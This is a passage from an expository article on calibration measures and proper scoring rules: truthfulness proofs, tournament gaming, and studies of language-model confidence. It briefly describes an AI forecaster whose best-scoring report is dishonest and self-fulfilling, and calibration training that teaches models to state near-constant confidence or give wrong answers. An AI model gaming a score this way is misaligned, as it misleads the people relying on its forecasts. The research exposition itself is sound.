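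Most papers instead score only the confidence in the classifier's top answer. This doesn't preserve truthfulness, because the classifier's report then also determines which event the measure scores. In one of Lu and colleagues' examples, there are 100 equally common classes, and an honest classifier narrows each case down to two classes, with true probabilities of 90% and 10%. Another classifier has no information about the cases and gives every class 1%. If it always breaks the tie the same way, it names the same class every time and is right 1% of the time, so it is calibrated.

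An event with a 90% chance of occurring has a variance of 0.09, while one with a 1% chance has a variance of about 0.01. The honest classifier's expected error is therefore about nine times the ignorant one's when the measure scores only the top answer. When the measure scores each class separately, the ignorant classifier's expected error is 5.5 times the honest one's.

If someone chooses the confidences after a model's answers are fixed, the choice can't affect which events the measure scores. Each answer is either right or wrong, so the guarantee for yes-or-no questions applies again.

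On CIFAR-100, scoring each class separately with squared gaps largely avoided the ranking reversals that affected binned ECE. Versions of the networks with better log loss generally also had lower calibration error, with both 20 and 2,000 bins, though there were a few exceptions in comparisons between different networks. Lu and colleagues explain this pattern by proving that, for a calibrated classifier, the expected value of their measure is the Brier score times a constant that doesn't depend on the classifier. The networks were only approximately calibrated after temperature scaling, so the proof doesn't apply to them exactly.

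### Random subsampling for forecasts made in sequence

These measures lose their guarantee when the forecaster sees each outcome before making the next forecast. In the earlier three-day blocks, for example, the misreporting forecaster's ATB is zero at the end of every block, while the honest forecaster's is usually positive. The proof fails because the forecaster can use past outcomes to decide which days to group together.

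Haghtalab and colleagues designed a measure, subsampled smooth calibration error, that makes misreporting a less reliable way to cancel an existing error. A fair coin is tossed for each day, and only the days with heads are kept. The measure is the total smooth calibration error on those days, averaged over all possible sets of tosses. A misreport can cancel the original error only when the sample contains both.

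In the three-day blocks, this removes the whole advantage. An honest forecaster makes one error of 0.5 in each block, too high or too low with equal chance. The coin toss excludes that error half the time, so the block contributes 0.5, −0.5 or zero with probabilities of 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. A misreporting forecaster makes two opposite errors of 0.5 in each block. Half the time the sample contains both or neither, and the block contributes zero. Otherwise it contains only one, and the block contributes 0.5 or −0.5 with equal chance. The probabilities are the same for both forecasters, so each has an expected error of about 0.0094 per forecast over 100 blocks.

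The measure still gives some reward for misreporting when the forecaster needs fewer misreports to repair calibration. When all 100 uncertain days come first, about eight misreports are enough. They add little noise, and the expected error falls to about 0.0069, roughly a quarter below the honest forecaster's. It would fall to zero without subsampling.

Haghtalab and colleagues prove that an honest forecaster's expected error is never more than a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable error, even if the outcomes depend on each other. Any forecast for a fair coin toss will miss by at least 0.5 at least half the time. Random sampling turns these misses into noise that later forecasts cannot fully remove, and the honest forecaster's error grows at the same rate as this noise.

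A low score still doesn't prove that a forecaster knows anything. Haghtalab and colleagues also show that a forecaster with no knowledge of the weather can keep the total error over T forecasts from growing faster than about $\sqrt{T}$, whatever the weather. An honest forecaster's total error over T fair coin tosses grows at the same rate.

### Measures that protect people who act on forecasts

Smooth calibration error can be small even when people lose by acting on the forecasts, as with the forecaster who says 62% on the wetter days and 68% on the drier ones. In *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, Qiao and Zhao (2025) looked for a measure that would limit these losses without rewarding misreporting.

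Qiao and Zhao started from U-calibration error, the largest regret of any user with limited stakes, compared with acting on the best single forecast every day. They call a measure decision-theoretic if it is always at least some fixed fraction of the U-calibration error, so that a low value guarantees low regret for all such users.

U-calibration error rewards misreporting in two ways. First, it encourages forecasters to hedge by exaggerating their uncertainty, and subsampling doesn't remove this incentive. The second incentive arises because users change their decisions abruptly. For example, a builder whose cost is 0.5 does opposite things after forecasts of 49.9% and 50.1%.

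An honest forecaster can suffer from this in an extreme case. Suppose the true chance of rain is always very close to 50%, and that it rises slightly after a wet day and falls slightly after a dry one. Each change is a third of the size of the last, so all later chances stay above a wet day's chance and below a dry day's. By the end, some number c is higher than the chance on every wet day and lower than the chance on every dry day. A builder whose cost of covering the site is c, and who follows the honest forecasts, leaves the site uncovered on every wet day and covers it on every dry day. This costs about 0.75 a day, compared with 0.50 for covering it every day. If the forecaster had said 50% every day, nobody's average regret would have stayed large.

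Qiao and Zhao prove that some conflict of this kind is unavoidable. Suppose a measure is decision-theoretic, and a forecaster who says 50% for each of T fair coin tosses has a total error that grows no faster than $\sqrt{T}$. Then in some situations an honest forecaster's total error grows in proportion to T, while someone who misreports can keep it to about $\sqrt{T}$.

But the example needs absurdly precise probabilities. If the first change is 0.001, the changes are smaller than $10^{-16}$ by the thirtieth day. Qiao and Zhao therefore also consider weather in which each day's true chance includes some random noise, which the forecaster can see. For this setting they propose the step calibration error:

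$$\max_{\alpha}\ \Bigl|\sum_{r_t\le\alpha}(y_t-r_t)\Bigr|.$$

This is the greatest distance from zero in Arrieta-Ibarra and colleagues' cumulative plot, apart from division by the number of forecasts, if the plot treats equal forecasts as one group. Qiao and Zhao average it over random samples of the days, as Haghtalab and colleagues did with smooth calibration error. The resulting measure is decision-theoretic, complete and sound. When the outcomes are independent, an honest forecaster's expected error is at most a fixed multiple of the lowest achievable error. When the outcomes are dependent, the multiple grows very slowly as the noise in the true probabilities shrinks, and the bound includes a small added term. U-calibration error still heavily rewards misreporting under the same noise, because forecasters can still gain by hedging.

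### Why no sequential measure is perfectly truthful

Both subsampled measures are only approximately truthful. Gokul and colleagues proved in 2026 that no complete and sound measure can be exactly truthful, even if the outcomes are independent.

They illustrate the idea with a measure that ignores the order of the days. Suppose each of the first ten days has a 50% chance of rain, and the next ten days are certain to be rainy. The chance that the first ten days will all be dry is 1 in 1,024. If that happens, an honest forecaster's record looks badly calibrated, because all ten forecasts of 50% were for days that stayed dry. A forecaster who keeps saying 50% for the next ten days will instead have 20 such forecasts, half of them for rainy days, which looks perfectly calibrated. If the measure gives the second record a lower error, the best strategy is to forecast honestly unless the first ten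 days are all dry, and in that case to keep saying 50%. This strategy does better than honesty in one case out of 1,024 and equally well in the rest.

The full proof also covers measures that take order into account. It compares two kinds of random record:

- In the calibrated record, every forecast is 50% and a fair coin decides each day's weather.
- In the miscalibrated record, a fair coin again decides the weather, but the forecast is 100% on every wet day and 50% on every dry one.

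Given enough days, a complete and sound measure must give the miscalibrated record a higher expected error. If the calibrated record is changed into the miscalibrated one a day at a time, at least one of these changes must therefore raise the expected error. The only difference on that day is that, if it rains, the forecast is 100% instead of 50%. So there must be some earlier record after which a forecast of 50% on a wet day has a lower expected error than one of 100%. Independent weather can be set up so that it can produce this earlier record and is certain to bring rain on the day in question. A forecaster who reaches that day with that record gains by saying 50% instead of 100%.

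The gain may be tiny because the required record may be very unlikely. With T forecasts, the proof guarantees a gain of at least $2^{2-T}/T$ times the difference in expected error between the two kinds of record. For 20 forecasts, that is about two ten-millionths of the difference.

Gokul and colleagues also show that weakening completeness and soundness doesn't help. Suppose every event has a 75% chance, and one forecaster always says 75% while another always says 50%. Under any perfectly truthful sequential measure, the expected error for saying 50% is at most three times the expected error for saying 75%. If the honest forecaster's error vanishes as the data grow, the other forecaster's does too, so the measure can't detect even this simple miscalibration. Gokul and colleagues report that Pahan Dewasurendra independently proved related impossibility results in two 2026 manuscripts, *No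 perfectly truthful sequential calibration measure* and *Characterizing perfect truthfulness in continuous online calibration*. Dewasurendra's results assume the measure is truthful even when outcomes depend on each other, while Gokul and colleagues' main theorem assumes this only for independent outcomes.

### A nearly truthful measure

Gokul and colleagues then built a complete and sound measure that comes very close to being truthful. It has two steps:

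1. Calculate the average smooth calibration error, subtract a small allowance for noise and replace any negative result with zero.
2. Add a small multiple of the Brier score.

After the first step, an honest forecaster with a long record almost always has an error of zero, so they have almost nothing to gain by misreporting. The second step makes any remaining gain small relative to the total error. No strategy has a lower expected Brier score than honesty, so every forecaster's expected total is at least as large as the part of the honest forecaster's total that comes from the Brier score.

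For example, the allowance and the multiple can both be $T^{-1/4}$. For large enough $T$, the honest forecaster's expected error is then at most $1+e^{-\sqrt{T}/64}$ times the lowest achievable error. If a million forecasts are enough for the theorem to apply, this bound is about 0.00002% above the minimum.

With shorter records, the measure barely checks calibration. For 1,000 forecasts, the allowance is 0.18. C, who forecasts 1.0 and 0.2 when the observed frequencies are 0.9 and 0.3, has a smooth calibration error of about 0.04, so the first step gives C zero. The allowance falls below 0.04 only after about 390,000 forecasts. Until then, the measure usually ranks A, B and C by their Brier scores alone. With a smaller allowance, the measure would detect C's miscalibration sooner, but its guarantee of truthfulness would be weaker.

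### How much do truthful measures reward information?

A truthful measure removes the reward for hiding information, but it may give almost no reward for having any. Suppose someone draws T questions at random from a large pool, and let p be the true probability for each. Averaging the constant in the error formula over the draws gives an honest forecaster an expected ATB of $\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]/T$. Someone who always states the base rate $\bar{y}$ has an expected ATB of $\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})/T$. In both cases this is the expected Brier score divided by T. Since $\bar{y}$ is the average of p, honesty lowers the expected ATB by only

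$$\frac{\bar{y}(1-\bar{y})-\mathbb{E}[p(1-p)]}{T}=\frac{\mathrm{Var}(p)}{T},$$

which is the honest forecaster's resolution divided by the number of questions.

Suppose half the questions in the pool have a true probability of 0.9 and half have 0.3. A reports these probabilities and B always says 0.6. C again says 1.0 and 0.2. For 1,000 questions, the expected scores are:

| Forecaster | Brier score | ATB |
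|---|---|---|
| A | 0.15 | 0.00015 |
| B | 0.24 | 0.00024 |
| C | 0.16 | 0.0042 |

A beats B by 0.09 in the Brier score but by only 0.00009 in ATB. Even that small advantage exists only because the number of questions of each kind varies between draws. If the test always contained exactly 500 of each, B's errors on the two kinds would offset each other, and A and B would have the same expected ATB.

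Chance can easily hide such a small difference. By a normal approximation, B would have a lower ATB than A on about 45% of randomly drawn tests. Longer tests would not help, because the difference shrinks as fast as the noise. Under the Brier score, A's lead on 1,000 questions is about 12 standard deviations, so B would almost never score better. ATB also ranks C far behind B, although C's forecasts are much more useful to most builders.

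Using more bins in the equal-sized-bin measure increases the reward for information. With m bins and T questions, a calibrated forecaster's expected error is m/T times the Brier score. On 1,000 questions, ten bins give A and B expected errors of 0.0015 and 0.0024. With 1,000 bins, each bin holds a single forecast and, as Lu and colleagues point out, the measure is the Brier score. A's advantage is then 0.09, but the measure is no longer complete. The measure stays complete only if the number of bins grows more slowly than the number of questions, and A's expected advantage over B then shrinks towards zero as the test gets longer.

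## Can resolution measures and proper scoring rules be gamed too?

Calibration measures do little to reward informative forecasts. Sharpness, resolution and AUROC are meant to measure informativeness directly, while proper scoring rules reward both informativeness and calibration. Forecasters and evaluators can game all of these too, but in different ways.

Sharpness is the easiest measure to exploit. Someone who tosses a coin for each question, forecasting 0 on heads and 1 on tails, gets about the highest possible variance of forecasts, 0.25, without knowing anything. Their Brier score would be about 0.5, twice what they would get by forecasting 50% every time.

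### Resolution when no forecast repeats

Random forecasts can't raise true resolution, which depends on how often the event really happens after each forecast. But analysts have to estimate those frequencies from a limited number of outcomes, which can make resolution look much higher than it is.

B says 0.6 on all 1,000 questions, so B's resolution is zero. B then adds random digits, saying 0.60013 on one question and 0.59987 on another, so that no two forecasts are equal. Each forecast now forms its own group, with an observed frequency of 0 or 1. The estimated resolution becomes 0.6 × 0.4² + 0.4 × 0.6² = 0.24. This equals the uncertainty term, which *Boldness-Recalibration for Binary Event Predictions* (2023) describes as perfect resolution.

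Larger groups reduce the error. If an analyst sorts B's forecasts into m groups of equal size, the expected estimate of resolution is 0.24 × (m − 1)/999.

| Groups | Questions in each | Estimated resolution | Estimated Brier score after recalibration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 10 | 100 | 0.002 | 0.238 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.024 | 0.216 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.24 | 0 |

The last column estimates the potential score, the best score that recalibration could achieve. Bröcker (2012), in *Estimating reliability and resolution of probability forecasts*, showed that such estimates are too optimistic, because the analyst uses the same outcomes to choose the corrections and to score them. B's true potential score is 0.24, because the extra digits mean nothing. Bröcker warned against judging forecasts only by the estimated reliability and resolution terms, and recommended better estimators for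 both the Brier score and the log score.

The extra digits don't improve B's Brier score, because with 1,000 groups the estimated reliability term also rises to 0.24 and the two errors cancel. Comparing the two terms exposes the trick. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) calls a forecast useful if its resolution is larger than its reliability term, which is the same as beating the base rate. B's forecast doesn't meet this standard because its two terms are equal.

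An analyst can also learn the corrections on one set of questions and test them on another, where B's digits would be useless. The digits would also be useless to Foster and Hart's calibeating rule, because it uses only earlier outcomes and no forecast would repeat.

### Resolution when the wording changes

Rewording questions can change resolution even when the forecasts contain the same information. A is calibrated and says 0.9 on half the questions and 0.3 on the other half. If the organizer had asked the opposite of every question in the 0.3 group, A would have said 0.7 on those questions, and the answer would have been yes 70% of the time. A's Brier score would still be 0.15, but the base rate would rise from 0.6 to 0.8, the uncertainty term would fall from 0.24 to 0.16, and resolution would fall from 0.09 to 0.01.

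This matters most in tournaments with questions on many subjects. Merkle and Hartman (2018), in *Weighted Brier score decompositions for topically heterogenous forecasting tournaments*, studied a four-year tournament sponsored by IARPA, a US intelligence research agency. Its questions covered elections, wars, disease and financial markets, so which outcome to list first was arbitrary. They suggest relabelling the outcomes at random many times and averaging the results. For A, this would give a resolution of about 0.10 however the organizer worded the questions.

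### AUROC and question difficulty

AUROC depends only on the order of the forecasts. C says 1.0 where A says 0.9, and 0.2 where A says 0.3, but both have an AUROC of 0.81. Someone who said 0.02 and 0.01 instead would also have an AUROC of 0.81, even though their Brier score would be 0.58, much worse than B's 0.24.

Reporting ECE as well would show that those probabilities are far too low. But a forecaster can do well on both measures and still lack the information a user needs. Xia, Ulmer and colleagues (2026), in *Calibration Is Not Enough*, showed this with a simulation of 100,000 questions with ten answers each. Each question had a difficulty d, drawn uniformly from 0 to 1, and each answer was right with probability 1 − d. They then compared four ways of assigning confidence to the answers.

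| Confidence | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 if the answer is right, 0 if wrong | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.00 |
| 1 − d, whatever the answer | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.83 |
| 0.5 for every answer | 0.00 | 0.25 | 0.50 |
| 1 with probability 1 − d, otherwise 0 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.67 |

A confidence of 1 − d is the same for every answer to a given question, right or wrong. Xia and colleagues call its ECE perfect, and its true ECE is zero because 1 − d is exactly the chance that an answer is right. Its AUROC is high because right answers tend to come from easy questions and wrong answers from hard ones. Among answers to the same question, the AUROC would be 0.5.

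Knowing the difficulty is still useful for some things, such as deciding which questions to pass to an expert. But it wouldn't help anyone choose the best of the ten answers, so their choice would be right half the time, even though about 91% of the questions have at least one right answer. Xia and colleagues propose also measuring sensitivity, and 1 − d scores zero on it because sensitivity is how much the confidence changes when the meaning of the answer changes.

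### Skill scores and the reference forecast

A skill score compares a forecaster with a reference forecast. *Interpreting the skill score form of forecast performance metrics* defines it as the gain in accuracy as a share of the total possible gain. For the Brier score, this is

$$\text{skill} = 1-\frac{\mathrm{BS}(\text{forecaster})}{\mathrm{BS}(\text{reference})}.$$

With the base rate as the reference, A's skill is 1 − 0.15/0.24 = 0.375 and B's is zero. CAWCR's *Forecast Verification*, a guide from an Australian weather research centre, lists two other common references: random chance and persistence, which assumes that conditions won't change. Suppose the questions are about rain, it rains on 60% of days, and each day's weather is independent of the day before. A persistence forecast would be wrong on 48% of days, for a Brier score of 0.48. Relative to persistence, A's skill is 0.69 and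 B's is 0.50, although B knows only the base rate.

Mixing groups with different base rates can also create apparent skill. In *Measuring forecast skill*, Hamill and Juras (2006) imagine a planet with two small islands where forecasting the weather is impossible. Each island's daily maximum temperature varies at random with a standard deviation of 1, around an average of α on one island and −α on the other. The event being forecast is a maximum temperature above zero. Each island's forecasts are drawn at random from its usual range of temperatures, so they contain no information about any particular day.

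When α is zero, the measured skill is zero. As α grows, the skill rises, because the forecasts differ between the islands and the reference forecast doesn't. If α is 1, for example, the temperature is above zero on 84% of days on the warm island and 16% on the cold one. Someone who always gave those two probabilities would have a Brier score of 0.13, compared with 0.25 for the base rate of both islands combined. Their skill would be 0.47 and their AUROC 0.84.

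Hamill became interested in the problem after reporting five-day wind forecast results that seemed better than experience would suggest. Large differences between places can also hide real differences between forecasters, because even mediocre forecasts then score nearly perfectly.

An evaluator can produce the same effect by adding easy questions. Suppose we add 1,000 questions to B's test about events that everyone knows won't happen, and B gives each a probability of 0. B's skill rises from zero to 0.43 and its AUROC from 0.50 to 0.86, although B still can't distinguish the events in the original questions that will happen from those that won't.

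Hamill and Juras recommend scoring each group separately. If users need a single number, the evaluator can average the skill scores, weighted by the number of forecasts in each group. Adding up the Brier scores before calculating skill would give more weight to groups with uncertain outcomes. For example, suppose one place has a base rate of 50% and its forecaster has no skill, while another has a base rate of 5% and a perfect forecaster. With equal numbers of forecasts, the average skill is 0.50, but adding up the Brier scores first gives 0.16. Separate scoring requires the evaluator to know which groups matter, and very small groups give noisy results.

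### Why the Brier score rewards honesty

If a forecaster believes that an event has probability q and reports p, the algebra used earlier to derive the reliability term shows that the expected Brier score is

$$\mathbb{E}[(p-y)^2] = (p-q)^2+q(1-q).$$

The forecaster can't change q(1 − q), and (p − q)² is zero only when p equals q. Only an honest forecast therefore gets the best expected score, which makes the Brier score strictly proper.

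The log score is also strictly proper, because its divergence is zero only when p equals q. But it penalizes errors about rare events much more heavily than the Brier score does. Suppose a forecaster believes that an event has a 1% chance but reports 0.1%. This raises the expected Brier score by less than 1% and the expected log loss by about 25%. The log score therefore gives forecasters a stronger reason to distinguish very small probabilities.

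An evaluator can still influence a comparison by choosing between proper scores after seeing the forecasts. *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) gives an example in which an event has a 70% chance and two forecasters say 90% and 51%. The Brier score favours the 51% forecast, which has an expected penalty of 0.0361, compared with 0.0400 for the 90% forecast. The spherical score, which is also strictly proper, favours the 90% forecast.

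### Bad scores on hard questions

Haghtalab and colleagues point out that no proper score is complete, so neither the Brier score nor the log score is a calibration measure. Someone who says 50% before every toss of a fair coin is calibrated, but their Brier score will be 0.25 and their log loss 0.69 however many tosses there are.

A bad score may therefore mean only that the questions were hard. Suppose another forecaster says 80% for events that happen 95% of the time. Their Brier score is 0.0475 + 0.0225 = 0.07, far better than the honest coin forecaster's, even though every forecast is 15 percentage points too low.

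### Choosing which questions to answer

Forecasters who can choose their questions can improve their average score by avoiding the hard ones. Suppose half the questions in a tournament are about events with a 95% chance and half about events with a 60% chance. A forecaster who knows these probabilities and answers every question honestly has an expected Brier score of 0.144. Answering only the easier questions would lower it to 0.048. Even a forecaster who said 80% on each of the easier questions and skipped the rest would have an expected score of 0.07, which is better than that of the honest forecaster who answered every question.

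In *Alignment Problems With Current Forecasting Platforms*, Sempere and Lawsen (2021) work out which questions a forecaster should skip to keep their average squared error low. If that average is p(1 − p), they should skip any event with a chance between p and 1 − p, even if they know that chance exactly. For example, a forecaster with an average of 0.09 should skip everything between 10% and 90%. Any forecast between 30% and 70% would make that average worse whatever happened, because its squared error would be more than 0.09.

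Some tournaments allow for difficulty by subtracting the other forecasters' average Brier score from each forecaster's own. Forecasters can still gain by skipping questions if the ranking uses the average difference per question. Suppose every other forecaster gives an event a 5% chance and one forecaster knows it won't happen. Saying 0% would beat the others by only 0.0025, so a forecaster with a larger average lead would do better to skip the question.

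If the ranking instead uses the total difference, forecasters benefit from answering every question, even if they know nothing. Suppose two people say 40% and 80%, and a third copies their average, 60%. If the event happens, the third person's squared error is 0.16, compared with an average of 0.20 for the other two. If it doesn't, the errors are 0.36 and 0.40. The third person gains 0.04 either way, because the Brier score of an average forecast is never worse than the average of the individual forecasts' scores.

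Sempere and Lawsen report that one of them, who was among the top 50 forecasters on the website Metaculus, thought someone could reach its top 100 within a few months just by copying the community's median. The site's points system also favoured people who answered many questions. Sempere and Lawsen add that a forecaster scored relative to the crowd could create fake accounts and make bad forecasts with them.

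Two suggested remedies are to require everyone to answer every question, or to fill in the crowd's median for any question a forecaster skips. Filling in the median removes the advantage of skipping hard questions, but gives less credit to people who forecast early. Requiring every answer still leaves a model some control over which events are scored when it chooses both its answer and its confidence.

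### Prizes for the best score

A proper score rewards honesty only if forecasters want to improve their expected score. In a contest with one prize, they want to finish first. Witkowski and colleagues describe two forecasters, one who thinks an event has an 80% chance and another who thinks it has a 90% chance. If both report honestly, the first wins only if the event doesn't happen, which they think has a 20% chance. If the first reported 95% instead, they would win whenever the event happened, which they think has an 80% chance, but their expected Brier score would worsen from 0.16 to 0.1825.

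Some contestants plan this way. Andrew Landgraf won a 2017 contest to predict US college basketball games on the data-science site Kaggle. He told Kaggle that he had modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

Sempere and Lawsen ran 10,000 simulations of a tournament with ten yes-or-no questions. Ten skilled forecasters reported honestly. Five others were just as skilled, but each moved their forecast closest to 50% to 0% or 100%, chosen at random. These five did best, and the honest skilled forecasters did worst, behind even a group with much larger errors. In another simulation, with 30 questions about quantities, a perfect forecaster reached the top five about 10% of the time, while some contestants with distorted forecasts did so about 15% of the time. The sizes of these effects depend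 on the assumed mix of contestants.

Monroe, Thilagar and colleagues (2025) proved in *Hedging and Approximate Truthfulness in Traditional Forecasting Competitions* that adding questions doesn't always make honesty the best strategy, though many organizers hope it will. A forecaster who is much better than their rivals can gain by moving their forecasts towards those of the rivals, which makes the difference between their scores and the rivals' less variable.

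Suppose two forecasters compete on ten questions, each about an event with a 10% chance. One knows this, and the other says 50% every time. If the informed forecaster says 10%, they win when fewer than three events happen and tie when exactly three do. If they say 30%, they win when fewer than four happen and tie when exactly four do. If a coin toss decides ties, saying 30% raises their chance of winning from about 96% to 99%, although it worsens their expected Brier score from 0.09 to 0.13.

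With 100 questions, the informed forecaster would almost certainly win with or without hedging, so hedging would gain very little, and even a small payment for accuracy would outweigh it. But someone who cared only about winning would still prefer to hedge. Monroe and colleagues also found that two contestants will report almost honestly if each has a realistic chance of winning and is unsure enough about the other's forecasts and the outcomes.

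Witkowski and colleagues proved that no contest that picks its winner without a random draw can always make honesty strictly better than every other strategy. They propose a lottery instead. Let R be one minus a forecaster's squared error on a question. With n contestants, forecaster i wins with probability

$$\frac1n+\frac1n\Bigl(R_i-\text{average }R\text{ of the others}\Bigr).$$

The other contestants' scores don't depend on i's report, so i does best by maximizing i's own expected score. In the example with beliefs of 80% and 90%, the forecaster who believes 80% expects a 50.5% chance of winning if they honestly report 80%, and a 49.4% chance if they report 95%.

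This lottery depends too much on luck to identify the best forecaster. In a contest of n people, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2/n, so even a perfect forecaster competing in a group of 100 would win at most 2% of the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. As the number of independent questions grows, the most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches 100%. Forecasters do best by reporting honestly under this scheme if they believe the questions are unrelated.

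Even then, the lotteries discard some information. On 100 questions like those in the earlier example, A would beat B about 82% of the time under the lotteries, but almost every time if ranked by total Brier score. Monroe and colleagues report that organizers have seldom adopted these schemes.

Exaggerated forecasts don't always make the crowd less accurate. Witkowski and colleagues cite a model in which a simple average of strategic forecasts is more accurate than one of honest forecasts. But they note that more sophisticated ways of combining forecasts usually beat a simple average and can make use of honest reports.

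### Questions that can close early

A proper score can also stop being proper when a tournament averages it over time. Sempere and Lawsen found this problem on Good Judgment Open, a public forecasting site. The site averages each forecaster's daily Brier scores over the time a question is open, and a question may close early if the event happens.

Suppose a question is due to stay open for 52 weeks. There is a 10% chance that the event will happen at the end of week two, and if it doesn't happen then, it won't happen at all. A forecaster says p for the first two weeks and then, if the question is still open, says zero. If the event happens, those two weeks make up the whole score. If it doesn't, they make up only 2/52 of it. The expected score is

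$$0.1(1-p)^2+0.9\times\frac{2}{52}\,p^2,$$

which is lowest when p is about 0.74. Saying 74% gives an expected score of 0.026, compared with 0.081 for honestly saying 10%.

The fix is to weight each day as a fraction of the question's planned length. If the event in a year-long question happens after two weeks, the score then counts for only 2/52 as much as a full year's, and forecasters again do best by reporting their true probabilities. Sempere and Lawsen report that Good Judgment pointed out the flaw during the IARPA tournament, but other participants voted not to fix it. Good Judgment's in-house platform for its top forecasters uses a proper score.

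Some evidence suggests that forecasters respond to this incentive. On a question about whether Thailand's prime minister would leave office, the crowd's early forecasts looked too high, as the flawed score would encourage, but Sempere and Lawsen doubt that anyone did this on purpose. On another question, which could resolve as "yes" soon but as "no" only years later, one forecaster commented that they would get many points for a "yes" and probably wouldn't care about their score by the time it resolved as "no".

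### Forecasts that change the outcome

The proof that the Brier score is proper assumes that a forecaster's report doesn't change q. *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (2025) traces an explicit statement of this assumption to a 1956 paper by McCarthy. The assumption fails when people act on a forecast in ways that affect the event.

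Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023), in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules*, give the example of a newspaper's AI system that predicts whether a bank will suffer a run. Readers who see a high forecast withdraw their money. If the newspaper publishes a probability p, the chance of a run becomes

$$f(p)=p-\tfrac32\,(p-0.1)(p-0.6)(p-0.9).$$

After a forecaster publishes a probability p of a run, the actual chance of a run is f(p). The forecast is honest if f(p) = p, which is true at 10%, 60% and 90%. The expected Brier score is (p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)), so the forecaster can improve it by choosing a forecast that makes the outcome more predictable.

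| Published forecast | Resulting chance of a run | Expected Brier score |
|---|---|---|
| 3% | 8% | 0.078 |
| 10% | 10% | 0.090 |
| 60% | 60% | 0.240 |
| 90% | 90% | 0.090 |
| 100% | 95% | 0.054 |

The best-scoring forecast is 100%, which is slightly dishonest and makes a run almost certain. The log score would also favour a high forecast, about 97%.

Oesterheld and colleagues proved that every strictly proper score has this weakness in some situations, even when there is only one honest forecast. Under fairly mild assumptions about how forecasts affect events, the best-scoring report is almost never exactly honest, unless it is at an extreme such as 0 or 1. In their simulations with a score equivalent to the Brier score, errors of more than 5 to 10 percentage points were common.

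For yes-or-no events, they found a partial fix. If there is a limit on how strongly the forecast can affect the event, a score can bring the best report as close to honesty as desired by making the penalty for inaccuracy large relative to the reward for making the event more predictable. They also proved that no score can do this for events with more than two possible outcomes. Chan (2022), in *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction*, built a simple class of scores that discourages manipulation in a model of yes-or-no events.

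Another approach is to change how the forecaster learns. Oesterheld and colleagues show that some training methods lead to honest forecasts because each update ignores the forecast's influence on the outcomes. But honesty may not be enough to protect the bank. Forecasts of 10% and 90% are both honest and have the same expected Brier score, yet publishing 90% makes a run nine times as likely.

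## What happens when language models are scored or trained on calibration?

Researchers who score language models by ECE alone can choose the less informative measure of confidence. Training with a calibration reward usually lowers ECE a great deal, but some models achieve this by stating nearly the same confidence every time. A badly chosen reward can also teach a model to give wrong answers.

### Three measures of confidence

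*Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (Ghosh, Kumar and Garg, October 2026) applies Murphy's decomposition to three measures of confidence. It tests five small models from the open Qwen2.5 family on factual questions and mathematics problems.

- For stated confidence, the model chose one of five labels, from "certain" to "no idea", which the researchers converted to a probability.
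- For the probe, a simple classifier read the model's internal state before it answered and predicted whether repeated answers would disagree.
- For agreement, the model answered each question ten times, and the confidence depended on how far the answers agreed.

The researchers recalibrated the measures separately for each combination of model and question type. The ECE was 0.036 for stated confidence, 0.037 for the probe and 0.043 for agreement, and chance could explain the differences. The researchers had predicted that agreement would be the best calibrated and stated confidence the worst.

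Those figures come from a different set of questions for each measure. On the 842 test questions that had all three, the results were:

| Measure | ECE, 10 bins | ECE, 15 bins | Reliability term | Resolution | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.033 | 0.037 | 0.002 | 0.032 | 0.171 |
| Probe | 0.034 | 0.050 | 0.002 | 0.052 | 0.152 |
| Agreement | 0.068 | 0.070 | 0.008 | 0.064 | 0.147 |

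Stated confidence has the best ECE but the worst Brier score. Agreement has twice the resolution of stated confidence, which far outweighs the difference of 0.006 in the reliability term. The models answered 28% of these questions correctly, so the uncertainty term, which is the variance of the outcomes, is 0.202. Stated confidence accounts for about 16% of that variance and agreement for about 31%.

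Ghosh and colleagues explain that stated confidence kept its ECE low by staying near the base rate. In nine of the ten combinations of model and question type, it never rose above 50% after recalibration. Its resolution was modest, and some of that probably came from the recalibration, which gives higher confidence to easier groups of questions whatever the model says about each one. Recalibration raised the correlation between stated confidence and the probe from 0.09 to 0.83, mostly because some groups were harder than others. All three measures benefit from this effect, so agreement's advantage within each group is probably more than twofold.

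Measuring agreement takes about ten times as much computation. The shared questions cover only ten of the study's 30 combinations, so the exact ratio may not hold for larger models.

Stated confidence also depended heavily on how the researchers asked for it. Besides the labels, they asked for a number from 0 to 100, and they let the models answer or pass. A right answer earned one point, a wrong answer lost two and a pass earned nothing. Confidence rankings of the questions differed greatly between the three formats, with correlations between −0.07 and 0.25. Under this scoring, answering gives a higher expected score than passing whenever the chance of being right is above two thirds. Yet the models passed on 27% of the questions for which they had stated a confidence of 90 or more.

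### Recalibrating stated confidence

*Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior* (Kumaran, Daw and colleagues, 2026) compared stated confidence with token probability, the probability a model assigns to its chosen answer. Four models each answered 1,000 four-option factual questions. In a separate prompt, each model rated its answer on a ten-step scale from "no chance" to "almost certain".

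The researchers recalibrated the ratings by isotonic regression and the token probabilities by temperature scaling, using other questions to fit the corrections.

| Model | Stated: original ECE | Stated: recalibrated ECE | Stated: AUROC | Token probability: recalibrated ECE | Token probability: AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.241 | 0.018 | 0.53 | 0.033 | 0.63 |
| GPT-4o | 0.266 | 0.001 | 0.55 | 0.037 | 0.75 |
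| DeepSeek 671B | 0.159 | 0.032 | 0.56 | 0.107 | 0.68 |
| Qwen 80B | 0.187 | 0.005 | 0.60 | 0.079 | 0.70 |

Recalibration with isotonic regression removed most of the error in stated confidence, but the AUROC stayed between 0.53 and 0.60, close to chance, because this method never reverses the order of two confidences.

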